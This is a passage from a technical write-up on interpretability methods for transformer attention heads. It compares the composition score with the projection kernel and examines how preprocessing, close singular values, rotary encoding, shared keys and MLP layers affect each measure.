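After preprocessing, the projection kernel kept 57 of its 60 pairs, while the composition score kept 16. Across every pairing of query, key, value and output weights in the model, the correlation between scores before and after preprocessing averaged 0.989 for the projection kernel and fell as low as 0.546 for the composition score.

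The projection kernel was stable in GPT-2 small, but this is not guaranteed mathematically, because sufficiently uneven scales would move the subspaces too. The composition score is probably less stable because it depends on few directions, and rescaling a few coordinates can change which directions are strongest. For most of the top pairs that Yamagiwa and colleagues examined, the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms made up most of the squared score.

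The preprocessed weights are the better choice in principle, since they describe what a head reads from the normalised stream. In their main comparison of how well the two measures rank IOI heads, Yamagiwa and colleagues used the original weights, which may have put the composition score at a disadvantage. Preprocessing alone probably doesn't make the score reliable, because Merullo and colleagues also found the whole-head scores noisy, and they used TransformerLens at a time when it preprocessed weights by default.

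### Singular values that lie close together

Individual singular vectors can also change a great deal when the weights change only slightly. Suppose that a matrix changes by E, and let ‖E‖ be the most that E stretches any unit vector. Let g be the distance from the singular value σ_k to the nearest other singular value, or to zero if that is closer. Wedin's theorem, a standard result on singular vectors, implies that u_k and v_k each turn by an angle that satisfies

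```
sin(angle) ≤ √2 ‖E‖ / (g − ‖E‖)      if ‖E‖ < g
```

A large gap therefore protects a singular vector, while a small one leaves it free to mix with its neighbor. For example, take a head with singular values of 1.01 and 1:

```
before  [ 1.01  0 ]      after  [ 1.01  0.01 ]
        [ 0     1 ]             [ 0.01  1    ]
```

The change is about 1% of the matrix, but it turns both singular vectors by 32 degrees. For a later head that reads along (1, 0), the cosines with the two write directions change from 1 and 0 to 0.85 and 0.53. With singular values of 2 and 1, the same change would turn the vectors by only 0.6 degrees, and the bound would limit the turn to 0.8 degrees. The projection kernel stays at 1 in both cases because the two write directions still span the same plane.

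If a GPT-2 head had 64 singular values spaced evenly down to zero, the gaps would be 1.6% of the largest value. A change of about 0.65% of the largest value would then be enough to make the bound uninformative. The bound describes the worst case, and most changes of that size would turn a given vector much less.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the singular values of GPT-2's QK matrices are more even in the middle layers than in the early ones, and those of its OV matrices are more even in the middle layers than in the late ones. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, near the middle. Singular directions are more sensitive to small changes in the weights when the singular values are close together, so a label such as 8.6.2 could refer to a somewhat different direction after the weights are preprocessed, fine-tuned or rounded. This is worth checking before comparing results between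 studies.

Whole subspaces are more stable, but their stability depends on how far the smallest singular value is from zero. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the effective rank of GPT-2's weight matrices, which is 64 if all 64 singular values are equal and close to 1 if a single one dominates. The averages were fairly close to 64, but some heads were well below it, especially in W_O. In such heads, the projection kernel gives full weight to directions along which the head writes almost nothing, and those directions rotate most easily when the weights change. The effective rank of W_O is only a rough guide because it depends on how the OV matrix is factored into W_O and W_V.

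### Uneven inputs and growing outputs

The earlier example of two heads that share a plane showed that a higher composition score need not mean a stronger signal if the inputs vary unevenly. For inputs with an average x x^T of C, the average squared length of a matrix's output is

```
average of ‖M W x‖² = ‖M W √C‖²
```

where √C is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. This reduces to the squared Frobenius norm in the numerator of the score only when C is the identity.

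In that example, if the two inputs have typical sizes a and b, the average squared outputs are 81a² + b² for the aligned pair and 9a² + 9b² for the crossed pair. The comparison therefore reverses when b is more than three times a, and the crossed pair passes on the stronger signal.

An imbalance of this size is plausible in GPT-2. In the layer with the most uneven sparse autoencoder features, the most heavily used direction is about 7.5 times as long as the average. But this figure gives every feature equal weight, regardless of how often or how strongly the feature is active.

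One could measure C on real text and use it in the score. The right C for a writing head would come from the head's attention-weighted averages of normalised residual vectors, so it would depend on the head and the text.

The rise of the OV norms with depth in GPT-2 small doesn't change the composition score by itself, but it matters to the model.

Layer normalisation divides an early head's signal by the current size of the stream, so larger vectors from later heads dilute it. Suppose a head in layer 1 adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 20. If the stream has grown to length 100 by layer 11, the vector's length has dropped from 10% to 2% of the stream's, but its cosine with every read direction is unchanged.

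This could explain some questionable results. Several of the highest V-composition scores in GPT-2 small link heads in layer 1 to heads in layer 11, and preprocessing also adds links between distant layers for queries and keys. Some of these links may be real, but the score does not measure how much of the signal remains by layer 11.

### Rotary encoding and shared keys

With rotary position encoding, the attention logit depends on the distance d between the two tokens through a rotation R_d:

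```
s_ij = x_i^T (W_Q^T R_d W_K) x_j
```

A head thus has a different QK matrix for each distance. Suppose that W_Q and W_K both multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and that an earlier head writes along (1, 0):

| Rotation | QK matrix | Singular values | Q-composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | [9, 0; 0, 1] | 9 and 1 | 0.99 |
| 90° | [0, −3; 3, 0] | 3 and 3 | 0.71 |

No single cosine describes this head at all distances. At 90 degrees the two singular values are equal, so the singular vectors are arbitrary within the plane.

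The read subspaces are the same at every distance because R_d only mixes the head's internal dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues could therefore apply the projection kernel to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a rotary model, where it still ranked IOI heads better on average than the composition score. Their third model, BLOOM-560M, has no R_d because it encodes position by subtracting a distance penalty from the logit.

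Rotary encoding also makes comparisons with W_Q or W_K alone less arbitrary, because the matrix A inside a head now has to commute with every rotation. If each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, A can only scale and rotate each pair separately. This restriction supports the extension that Merullo and colleagues suggested for models with rotary encoding.

There is also some evidence that singular vectors remain meaningful under rotary encoding. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports that alignment can still arise when the toy model uses rotary encoding, both for features that should attract attention at any distance and for features whose effect depends on position. Pythia-160M, where the sparse patterns were found, also uses rotary encoding. But neither result tests a link between two heads.

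Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, to speed up text generation. Each layer of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 query heads but only two sets of key and value weights, so seven heads share each set. Yamagiwa and colleagues handled this by giving every head its own copy of the shared weights.

This makes the software run, but the projection kernel then gives seven heads identical scores for K-composition and V-composition. Because of these ties, the researchers left Qwen out of their search for hubs, heads that receive the strongest overlap from many earlier heads. The composition score can still distinguish the seven heads, because their different W_Q and W_O matrices weight the shared read directions differently.

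Copying the weights can also inflate results. In a separate test, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether heads with the same role have similar weights. Linear CKA, a general similarity measure used as a baseline, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.000 for key weights in BLOOM-560M and 0.046 in Qwen. Most of the difference is probably because heads in the same class that share keys count as perfect matches.

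### MLP layers between heads

All these measures skip the MLP layers. In GPT-2 each layer's MLP runs after its heads, so there are four MLP layers between duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9, and one even between heads 8.6 and 9.9. The earlier head's output remains in the stream, but each MLP layer also reads it and may add something in response. For a small signal and one MLP layer, the later head receives approximately

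```
M (I + J) W x
```

where J describes how the MLP's output changes with its input. If J turns the write direction u into −u, nothing arrives, even if the cosine between u and the read direction is 1. Conversely, J can turn a signal that the later head would ignore into one that it reads. J also depends on the text because the MLP is nonlinear, so no fixed matrix can take its place.

One workaround is to replace the MLP layers with something easier to follow. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who studied the weights of a replacement model that uses learned features in place of the MLP layers, and corrected the connections between features for interference. The learned components of Cao and colleagues also cover MLP matrices, so one could trace a signal into and out of an MLP layer one link at a time. Both approaches require training on activations.

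### Heads that share a computation

Any score for a pair of heads, however accurate, assumes that a head is the right unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests this assumption on small artificial problems. It trains transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, so the calculation they must carry out is known exactly. The model must keep a separate estimate of each factor, which it represents in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream.

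The perpendicular subspaces fit an earlier theoretical prediction. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives one subspace for each independent factor and proposes testing whether the subspaces overlap and whether their effective dimensions add up to that of the combined representation.

The ICML study finds that different heads need not handle different factors. A head may specialise in one factor, work with other heads on the same factor, or contribute to several. The outcome depends on how the data are generated, the number of heads and the course of training. The task determines only the total that all the heads contribute to each factor.

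A small example shows why. Two heads attend to two earlier tokens, and each passes on factors F and G with some strength:

| | Attention to tokens 1 and 2 | Strength for F and G |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, head 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Separate, head 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 1 |
| Shared, head 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Shared, head 2 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 |

In both versions, the two heads together take 0.75 of F from token 1 and 0.25 from token 2, and the reverse for G. Their combined output is the same, but the scores are not. Suppose that a later head reads only F:

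| | Composition score, heads 1 and 2 | Projection kernel, heads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shared | 0.95, 0.32 | 1, 1 |

The later head receives the same signal in both cases. In the shared version, the projection kernel does not distinguish the main supplier of F from the minor one. The composition score does distinguish them, but whether head 2 scores 0 or 0.32 depends on how training happened to divide the supply of F between the heads.

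Understanding what the heads do together requires combining their attention patterns with what the OV matrices pass on. The ICML study introduces effective subspace attention to do this, which recovers the contribution to each subspace even when the individual attention patterns look uninterpretable. Computing it requires running the model because it uses attention patterns.

It is unclear how common such sharing is in language models, where nobody knows the true factors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives faint evidence of it by comparing the subspaces of heads within one layer of a language model. Several heads in that layer attend to the previous token, and they seem to read from subspaces with little overlap and largely write to different subspaces as well. The paper describes these effects as very weak. If the pattern holds, an induction head may receive its information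 about previous tokens in parts from several heads, and a score for any one of those heads would capture only that head's part.
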